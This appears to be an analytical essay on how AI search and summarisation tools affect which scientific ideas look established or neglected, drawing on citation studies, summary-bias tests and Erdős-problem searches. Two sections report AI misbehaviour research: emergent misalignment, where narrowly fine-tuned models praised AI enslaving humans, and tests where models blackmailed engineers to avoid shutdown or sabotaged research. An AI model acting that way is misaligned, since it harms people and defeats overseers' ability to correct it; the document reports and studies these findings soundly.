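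Among their real references, papers with invented references cited authors who had published more and received more citations than those cited in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. This resembles the preference for well-known work that models show in the laboratory. Zhao and colleagues call the result suggestive, but inexperience could also explain it. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Newcomers may rely on famous names with or without AI, and the matching that Zhao and colleagues describe for real references doesn't include experience.

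Both results could be true, because Kusumegi and colleagues measured how often others had cited each paper, while Zhao and colleagues measured how prominent its authors were. A new preprint from a famous laboratory, for example, has prominent authors but hardly any citations. Researchers who cited more of these preprints would appear to favor rarely cited work by the first measure and prominent people by the second.

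### Research that uses AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) makes a broader claim that AI narrows science. The study analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. It mostly counts machine-learning methods used in the research itself, such as a neural network that sorts images of cells. A biologist who found every reference with ChatGPT but used no such method would count as a non-user. The study is therefore evidence about which topics researchers choose, and only indirectly about how they search the literature.

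Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a model to turn each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then measured how large a region random batches of AI papers and other papers covered. The median region was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Any set of papers that share a family of methods is also likely to be somewhat narrow. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful. A better search engine wouldn't change that, because a scientist may know about a neglected question and still have too little data to train a model on it.

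Hao and colleagues' other main result is more relevant to literature search. They measured how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other, which they call follow-on engagement, and found it was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. In a sample of 590 million pairs of papers with a shared reference, one paper cited the other in about 9 of every 100 pairs. A 22% reduction from that level would leave about 7. The most similar pairs without such a citation were much closer in topic than the most similar pairs with one. Hao and colleagues infer that some groups were doing overlapping work without knowing about each other. Some may instead have published at nearly the same time, or known of a rival's paper and left it out.

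Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found that the text of papers increasingly resembles recent work. They compared 26,400 papers on eight subjects with samples of work from the previous five years, keeping the samples the same size so that the growth of science wouldn't produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled a recent paper rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of matching pairs of papers rose from 290 to 1,310, but the number of those pairs in which one paper cited the other rose only from 27 to 36. Most matches probably involve conventional phrasing, which language models could spread without affecting what researchers read. But a stricter check found 139 pairs in 2025 that made essentially the same scientific point, compared with about 26 a year in 2015–2020. ChatGPT cannot have started the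 overall rise, which began in 2021, the year before its release.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they defined as novelty combined with later citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did well mainly by combining knowledge in unusual ways. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, since each paper can draw on an unusual mix of sources even if AI papers as a group concentrate on the same data-rich problems.

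The literature as a whole shows little sign of narrowing. Bekkerman and colleagues found no change in the variety of topics in mathematics and physics. Papers in computer science had been growing more alike since 2015, and an apparent drop in variety in biomedicine came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles. Zheng and colleagues found papers spreading more evenly across topics in major fields after 2022. However, as in the dispute over online journals, a trend can't show what would have happened without the technology.

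### What shared references would reveal

The studies of adopters describe individual reference lists or averages across them. They don't report how many references different authors share. Knowing this would help explain why field and laboratory results conflict.

AI tools may be leading many authors to the same unfamiliar papers. Adopters who work on the same topic would then share more references than before, even as each reference list became more varied. The lower citation counts that Kusumegi and colleagues found don't rule this out, because models can suggest the same papers even when those papers aren't famous, as they did in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment. If this is happening, the shared papers should become highly cited a few years later, too late to appear in data that end in 2024.

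The results may also differ because the tools differed. Some chatbots cited from memory, whereas Bing Chat could search the web. If so, authors who use the same tool should share the most references, and the overlap should change when a company changes its model or ranking. Authors who rely on a model's memory should share older, famous papers, while those who rely on search should share whatever ranks highly for their question. The same tool can also give different references when asked the same question twice. When *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* repeated a set of queries, between 34.2% and 95.5% of the references in the first answer appeared again in the second.

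A third explanation is that authors filter the tool's suggestions. They may ignore famous papers they already know, check the unfamiliar ones and keep those they find useful. Overlap in references should then stay level or fall among careful adopters, because people with different knowledge keep different papers, and rise among authors who accept suggestions unchecked. Zhao and colleagues' collection could be used to test this directly. If the explanation is right, papers with invented references should share more real references with one another than comparable papers do. Their finding about prominent authors gives this explanation some support. If AI has changed only how researchers write, overlap should change no more than their topics do.

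Any such test has to account for the growth of reference lists. Two lists of 40 papers, drawn at random from 1,000 relevant ones, share 40 × 40/1,000 = 1.6 papers on average. If both lists grow to 50, they share 2.5, an increase of 56%, even though the authors' preferences haven't changed. If the authors also search more widely and draw on 1,600 papers, the average falls back to about 1.6. A simple count of shared references could therefore show convergence where there is none, or miss it when authors read more widely but still favor the same papers.

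## When an idea looks established

An idea is established when repeated, independent tests support it under stated conditions, such as in particular models or patients. Tests are independent when they don't share data, methods or people that could make them all wrong in the same way. Researchers can seldom check all of this, so they rely on other signs, such as how often a paper is cited, whether other papers repeat its conclusion, and whether a prominent laboratory endorses it.

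Suppose that 500 papers cite the famous paper in the earlier invented example, about a model that admits its mistakes even to an unfamiliar overseer. Forty introductions repeat its conclusion, and a leading AI company mentions it approvingly. The evidence is still one experiment, but a summary can make it look like more through small changes of wording, even when every reference is real. "A widely cited paper reported" becomes "it is well known", the 40 introductions become "studies consistently show", and the company's approval becomes "leading researchers have confirmed".

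### A weak claim with 220,553 chains of support

Citation alone could make a claim look certain long before language models existed. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one such claim through the medical literature. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. At least 200 articles had described this as likely or as established fact. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

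He compared ten papers that reported relevant data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. That laboratory did not count how many muscle fibers were affected, and its reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands.

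The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each. The six papers with contrary data received about two each. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so other authors apparently avoided the findings rather than the researchers. Nobody published an argument against the contrary data.

Review articles then multiplied the apparent support. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that connect one paper to another. Suppose ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments. These 14 citations create 40 two-step paths from the ten papers to the experiments. If ten more papers each cite all of the first ten, they add 400 three-step paths, but there are still only four experiments. In the literature Greenberg studied, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew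 777-fold to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

Some citations also changed what the cited paper had reported. One study had found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. A suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" was later cited as the source for a statement that they come before other damage. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* separates these errors from mistakes in names or dates, and notes that people find misreported content hard to detect.

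Greenberg tested how much the one-sided citation mattered by simulating a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network. He studied a single claim, so his results can't show how often this happens. But they do point to a weakness in checking a summary against its sources, since a model could describe each of the review articles correctly and still pass on their errors.

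### What a consensus display counts

Some search tools, including Consensus, show the level of agreement among papers on a yes-or-no question. If the display gives each paper one vote, it counts the papers on each side. The literature Greenberg studied shows how much the result can depend on what is counted.

| What is counted | Share that supports the claim |
|---|---|
| The ten most authoritative papers in the network | 100% |
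| Citations that clearly support or criticize the claim | 97% |
| Citations to the ten data papers | 94% |
| The ten data papers, one vote each | 40% |

A tool that searched for the most prominent papers would therefore show unanimous support. Only four of those ten papers had tested the claim in patients' muscle. Five reported experiments in cell or animal models of the disease, and one was a review. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so even four is probably an overcount of the independent tests.

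Ten papers that rest on one dataset are not ten independent confirmations, because if the sample is unusual, all ten will be wrong together. If n studies estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent studies. Ten studies are therefore equivalent to ten independent ones when the correlation is 0, to 1.8 when it is 0.5, to 1.1 when it is 0.9, and to one when all the errors are identical.

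Repeated analyses of the same data are still useful, since they can reveal a mistake in the original calculation. New data are not always enough to confirm a finding, because another laboratory could have examined new patients with the same nonspecific reagents and reproduced the same error. A better display would group papers by dataset, laboratory and method before counting them, but the software would often need the full text to do this. Even the full text sometimes omits the connection, as in the two overlapping myositis papers.

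### A review that came out mainstream

A summary can make one school of thought look settled because the papers it draws on leave out the others. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, noticed this when comparing reviews on how food systems become more sustainable. They gathered 280 papers with help from several language models. Two researchers rated all of them and settled on the 31 most relevant, and Anthropic's model Claude separately rated its own top 31.

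Claude then wrote one review from its own selection of papers and another from the researchers' selection. The researchers edited the second to produce a third version. The review based on the papers Claude chose was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The one based on the papers the researchers chose, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and concerned with power. Nobody had asked for either orientation. Someone who read only the first review could reasonably conclude that researchers in the field saw the problem as mainly technical.

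The two selections had only six papers in common. Two random selections of 31 from 280 would share about 3.4 on average (31 × 31/280), so the overlap was not far above chance. Lahlou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the model favors mainstream work, which fits the preference for well-known papers described earlier. But the two researchers' original ratings didn't agree closely either, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher and Claude scored 0.17. The two researchers discussed their differences before agreeing on a list, and no second team of experts chose papers for comparison. A different pair of specialists might also have produced a rather different review.

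The same people who chose the papers for the second review also judged that review to be critical and the first to be mainstream. They already believed that institutions such as regulators and professional unions matter to the subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the selection of papers shapes a review than that AI selection always shapes it in the same direction.

Giving the model a good selection of papers did not fully solve the problem, because the unedited review based on the researchers' papers left out eleven of the 31. Both unedited reviews also did poorly at separating strong studies from weak ones, which makes it harder for a reader to tell whether a conclusion has good evidence behind it or just appears in several papers.

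### Summaries broader than the papers

Even when a summary includes the right paper, it can drop the limits on the finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models for this, using 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: turning a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present so that a study's result reads as generally true, and turning a description into a recommendation.

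One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 summarized it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

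The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion of these kinds, for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of the text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
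| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

When asked for accuracy, every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have caused them, but they did not test this. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes their output less random, reduced broad conclusions considerably, but most chat users can't change that setting.

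The medical abstracts matter most here because 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained a broad conclusion by these criteria, which left little room for a model to broaden them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the original papers' conclusions were justified, so a model could score perfectly by repeating an author's exaggeration.

Human specialists did better on the 100 full articles. Their summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, written by doctors for other doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions than the specialists'. This phrase is easy to misread because the figure is a ratio of odds, not frequencies. If specialists drew a broad conclusion in 30% of their summaries, the same ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little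 over twice as often.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would mislead hardly anyone. In one summary, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract has "was associated". In a more serious case, an abstract reported that surgeons could safely perform a procedure on patients with severely blocked leg arteries, and DeepSeek called the procedure "safe and effective". Both changes count equally in the percentages, which therefore overstate how often a reader would come away with a false belief.

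Companies have since replaced all ten models, and the study's results varied too much between models to predict how their successors behave. The study is more useful for knowing which errors to look for in a summary than for estimating how often they now occur.

### Emergent misalignment and its short version

In AI alignment, a short version of a finding can become much better known than the experiment behind it. Emergent misalignment is a well-known example. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the idea of AI enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

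The usual summary is that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it broadly misaligned. In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger, preregistered set. The effect was weaker in most of the other models tested, and it disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class.

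According to the paper's subtitle, narrow training "can produce" broadly misaligned models. Replacing "can produce" with "produces" turns the finding into a claim about language models in general, the first kind of broadening in Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme. A recommendation never to train models on insecure code would be the third kind, and would not account for the security-class result.

Follow-up experiments have made the basic effect much better established. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it at rates of up to 40% by training three families of models, including some very small ones, on bad medical, financial and sports advice. But they measured it mainly with the same eight questions, so their results are better evidence that the effect extends to new training data and models than that it extends to new situations. Researchers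 at OpenAI also reproduced the effect and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

By the definition above, it is established that narrow training can cause misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It is much less certain how often this happens outside these tests and how long the effect lasts through ordinary further training. A summary that cites all of these papers for the claim without these limits would be too broad, even though it has several real sources.

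### Whether alignment training carries over

The next case is harder because two statements from Anthropic seem to conflict about whether training a model to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in others. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that it can. The company had earlier reported that models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.

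| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

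The last row is surprising because the AI in those examples only advised a user who faced a dilemma, yet the training improved how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. The model also did better than the others on a separate automated audit of misbehavior. Training directly on scenarios like the tests improved test scores without a comparable improvement on audits. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

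The introduction to Kutasov and colleagues' paper states that the advice training reduced misbehavior "to zero", although the detailed results imply a rate of about 1%. The difference is small, but a tool that draws on introductions would pick up the stronger wording and could miss the limits described much later. The experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models, and the researchers lacked systematic evidence on whether the methods would keep working as models grew.

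Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. In this post, Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, explains why the team has turned toward immediate safety problems. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

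Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example asks a literature agent whether alignment training carries over to new situations. If the agent retrieves only *Teaching Claude Why*, she will probably read that it does, as long as the training teaches reasons as well as actions. If the agent retrieves only Lindsey's post, she will read that it usually doesn't. Either answer could represent its source fairly. She might also see both at different times and take the second as a correction of the first.

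The two claims are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that certain methods can carry over, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Both also report training that fails outside a narrow range. The remaining difference may come from the methods, the tests or the models. When Lindsey wrote, Anthropic already had Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much newer than the models in the experiments. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to run the successful methods on newer models and audit those models in situations far from the training.

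Retrieving more papers could make the answer look better supported without adding real support. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, improved how alignment training generalizes by first training models on documents about their intended values. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten alignment failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

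A display that gave each of the four sources one vote would now show 75% agreement that alignment training carries over. But all four come from Anthropic or its fellowship program, and Kutasov, Price and Marks worked on both *Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining*. The sources also test different things, and moving from giving advice to taking action is a larger step than moving from one deception benchmark to another. The count also depends on what the tool indexes. All four sources appeared on Anthropic's research sites, but Li and colleagues also released theirs as a paper, so a tool that searches only papers could find that positive result and miss Lindsey's warning.

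An accurate summary of the four would be that several methods have carried over to particular new tests, mostly on older or smaller models, but that Anthropic's researchers still find that methods often carry over poorly. The student could cite this as a promising result to test on newer models, but not as proof that a model trained to be honest with one overseer will be honest with another.

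## When an idea looks neglected

An idea is neglected when few people have worked on it. Researchers look for neglected ideas because they hope to find something new, and funders often treat neglect as a reason to pay for work. But both see only that a search returned little. There may be little work to find, or the work may exist where the tool could not reach it, for example behind a paywall or on a forum outside the index. The tool may also miss work it could have reached because that work uses different terms from the search, as happened with the workshop paper on "self-report" that the doctoral student's search missed.

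An empty page of results looks the same in all three cases, but she should start her experiment only if little work really exists.

### What an empty search can show

How much an empty search should change someone's mind depends mainly on recall, the share of all relevant works that a search finds. Suppose a researcher thinks that n relevant works exist with probability q, and otherwise none do. The search finds each existing work with probability r, independently of the others. If no work exists, the search always comes back empty. If n works exist, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^n. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that none exist, after an empty search:

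(1 − q) / ((1 − q) + q(1 − r)^n)

With even odds that a single work exists (q = 0.5 and n = 1) and a recall of r = 0.6, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. That is higher than the initial 50% but still a poor basis for claiming to be first. If r is 0, the formula gives 1 − q for any n, so the probability stays at 50%. This applies to forum posts when a tool doesn't index them, however well it searches everything else.

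If the alternative to no work is three works, the same recall of 0.6 gives 94%. A search that finds nothing is therefore better evidence against several existing studies than against just one, but a single failed experiment may be what the researcher most needs to know about.

The 94% also depends on the tool missing each work independently. If all three works are forum posts, the tool will probably find all of them or none. Say it has a 60% chance of covering the forum and finds everything there if it does. Its average recall is still 0.6, but it misses all three works 40% of the time, so the answer falls back to 71%.

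### How much AI tools find

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured how much of a known body of literature AI tools could find. Schultz had led an earlier review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and the review team had found 102 articles that use the phrase. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find as many articles containing the phrase as they could. They then ran two of the tools, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, again with a university library login.

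The last column of the table applies the formula above to each result, treating the share of articles found as r and starting from even odds that one work exists.

| Search | Articles found, of 102 | Chance that no work exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web interface | 7 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 54% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | 54% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 62% |
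| Codex | 42 | 63% |
| All five together | 57 | 69% |
| Claude Code with library login | 79 | 82% |
| Codex with library login | 82 | 84% |

Using several tools helps less than their number suggests. If the five tools had missed articles independently, they would have found about 78 between them. They found only 57, probably because the same barriers stopped several of them. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so the combined total could be somewhat higher.

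Most of the barriers had little to do with the model's ability. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles without the login. The site didn't block Codex, which found eight. The publisher Wiley offers older articles from the magazine *Weather* only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. Some barriers remain even with a subscription. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

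The five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. An idea that researchers tried and abandoned around 2000 is therefore more likely to look untried than one they are working on now.

These figures come from one topic, with one run of each tool on its cheapest paid plan. The task was also unusual. All 102 articles use the exact phrase "Spanish plume", so the tools didn't need to search for synonyms, but 84 of them mention it only in passing, often deep in the text. Someone who wants to know whether a topic is neglected would care more about the other 18, which discuss it at length. The tools found between 4 and 12 of those, a recall of 22% to 67%.

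AI tools can also make a neglected topic look well studied. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, each tool identified the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in depth, but also put many that only mentioned it in passing in the same category. Codex counted 84 in-depth articles, and Claude Code counted 52.

The researchers also asked these three tools what remained to be studied. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles themselves had named. Codex and Claude inferred others, such as tracing where the air comes from across many events, and their lists came close to the recommendations in the human review. That is a good result, but the tools had the complete set of articles. A tool that had found only 42 of the 102 would be inferring gaps partly from the absence of articles it couldn't access behind paywalls, a problem Al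 Kalbani and colleagues warn users about.

All three tools also proposed gaps in broader subjects, including the modelling of small-scale cloud processes. A collection of articles about the Spanish plume can't show that cloud modelling is neglected, because most work on cloud modelling would never mention the phrase "Spanish plume". In fact, two members of the team had helped write a review of 2,699 publications on how modellers represent such processes in a single weather model.

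Results can also change from one run to the next. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) ran 16 searches with four widely available tools and compared the results with a list a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Plain-language prompts often returned fewer papers than requested, and few of those were on the librarian's list. Rewriting the question as a structured keyword query gave records that were more complete and easier to check, but repeated runs still returned different sets of papers.

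Because of this instability, repeating a search can turn up papers that the first run missed. If a paper has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, three independent runs will find it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but no number of runs will find a paper that isn't in the index.

### Automated checks for novelty

In 2025 the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced a correct and elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years before, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a cautionary tale.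 When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a new chat whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. The first request had asked for an answer, not for a search of earlier work.

Systems that automate research usually include a novelty check, which compares a proposed idea with existing papers before the system spends computing time on it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, audited seven such checks, including those in two versions of the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects from idea to paper, and a filter by Si and colleagues. The researchers took 95 recent machine learning papers and had a model rewrite each one as four proposals that looked new, each more heavily disguised than the last. Each check then compared each proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers, once with the original paper in the pool and once without it.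 A separate test used 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later published, at least in part.

| Check | Copies rejected, original in pool | Copies rejected, original missing | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
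| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov (new) | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

ScholarEval passed every copy as new, even when it had the original to compare against, so its users would think every idea was new. Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything, so its users would think researchers had already tried nearly every idea. Liu and colleagues had to set the pass marks for ScholarEval, ResearchAgent and the second AI Scientist themselves, so the results for those three tools partly reflect their choices.

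Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. It did about as well as CoI-Agent on whole proposals and better on partly new ones. When the researchers added a known contribution to each of 100 novel ideas, ClaimNov kept 91 and CoI-Agent kept 76. Most research is partly new in this way, so a check that can only pass or fail a whole proposal will often mislead.

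The audit tested only judgment, because the researchers supplied the pools. But removing the original paper from a pool simulates a search that misses it. CoI-Agent then passed 92% of the copies as new, which was correct given the papers it had. If its own search found the original for 60% of copies, it would catch 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 61% of them, and pass the other 39% as new. Better judgment could barely improve that figure, because almost all the remaining errors would come from the search.

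These systems often fail to identify the right paper even when it is in the pool. For 160 proposals, the pool included a paper that a conference reviewer had named as the source of some supposedly new contribution. ClaimNov ranked that paper first for 21% of the proposals, while choosing the paper whose text was closest to the whole proposal was correct for 37%.

Skipping the literature review may also make automated research worse, apart from any question of credit. Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods to reduce alignment failures. When they removed the review step from the agents' work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

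### Solved problems on a list of open ones

In October 2025, AI search found published solutions to ten mathematical problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website listed as open. The site collects problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in scattered papers, and at the end of that month it listed 685 of 1,105 as open. Bubeck and colleagues explain that "open" in practice meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a solution and failed to find one.

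The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 each problem labeled open and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. It found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. The papers had been hard to find for several reasons.

| Problem | Where the result was | Why people had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 339 | One of about 700 works citing the source of the problem | The source is 100 pages long and lists many other problems |
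| 515 | A 1984 paper on subharmonic functions | It proves something more general in other vocabulary and never mentions Erdős |
| 750 (partial result) | A 1982 paper on a slightly different question | The reader has to add a short step of reasoning |
| 1043 | A 1961 paper | The solution is a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work is in an earlier paper in German |

All four would have been hard to find with a keyword search. GPT-5 could work from the statement of the problem, read candidate papers in detail and recognize the same mathematics in different words. For problem 750, it also supplied the missing step without being asked. As a graduate student, Sawhney had run into a simpler obstacle, a title that didn't identify the problem. He spent time on another Erdős problem before finding that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

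Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Sellke had written only that the website listed them as open. Weil assumed that problems with no solution in the database had never been solved, but the project's whole achievement was to find existing solutions that the database lacked.

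Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale when it set an AI agent to work on the 700 Erdős problems still marked open in December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The agent offered 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that human graders could settle, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The agent had found five of the 13 in the literature. It had solved another three itself, but people then discovered earlier solutions. The remaining five seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem.

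The number of seemingly new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found more of the earlier literature. The team still considers five an upper limit. Looking for earlier solutions and checking what each problem meant took longer than any other step. The team also lists three problems for which other people had announced AI solutions as new before someone found solutions already in print.

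The agent could answer 13 open Erdős problems, and eight of them already had known solutions. That share may not hold for the other open problems, because these 13 are probably the easiest. Feng and colleagues think that many of the solutions were too simple for anyone to have advertised them. For example, a remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they were settling an Erdős problem. Few people had paid attention to these eight problems, even though they had been solved.

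After the October finds, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting failed AI searches on the website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a result a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The December results allow a rough estimate of how reliable these certificates are. Six of the eight known solutions concern problems with lower numbers than some that GPT-5 had resolved in October, so those six were presumably on the website when it searched. If they were all still marked open, GPT-5 had found ten of at least 16 existing solutions, a recall of at most 63%. An empty search is therefore useful but limited evidence. Someone who was already 90% sure that nobody had solved a problem should become about 96% sure.

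Many Erdős problems really were open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 especially interesting and difficult ones that were open in August 2026, 17 of which had been solved by the end of October. The models Epoch AI tested could not have learned those solutions in training, because their training data ended in June at the latest. Still, Epoch AI cautions that it is often unclear how much of an announced AI solution was already in the literature.

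### Where alignment research appears

AI alignment has no equivalent of Bloom's list. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv to map the field's literature in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They found theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a separate 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main outlet.

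These counts don't mean that three quarters of alignment research was on the forum, because a post can be anything from a full experiment to a few paragraphs of speculation. The field has also grown a lot since 2022, so the proportions may be quite different now. Still, a search tool that covered only papers could have given a fair picture of applied work in 2022 while making theoretical ideas look almost untouched.

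Companies add a third outlet, their own research sites, which is where Lindsey's warning about alignment training appeared.

The coverage of the large indexes is less clear. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* reports partial coverage of the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site where some people discuss AI risk. Users who replied could not tell whether Google Scholar includes every post or filters them. This is little evidence about coverage of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and none about what Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, includes. Partial coverage may mislead people more than none would, since someone who sees a few forum posts in the results may assume the rest are there too.

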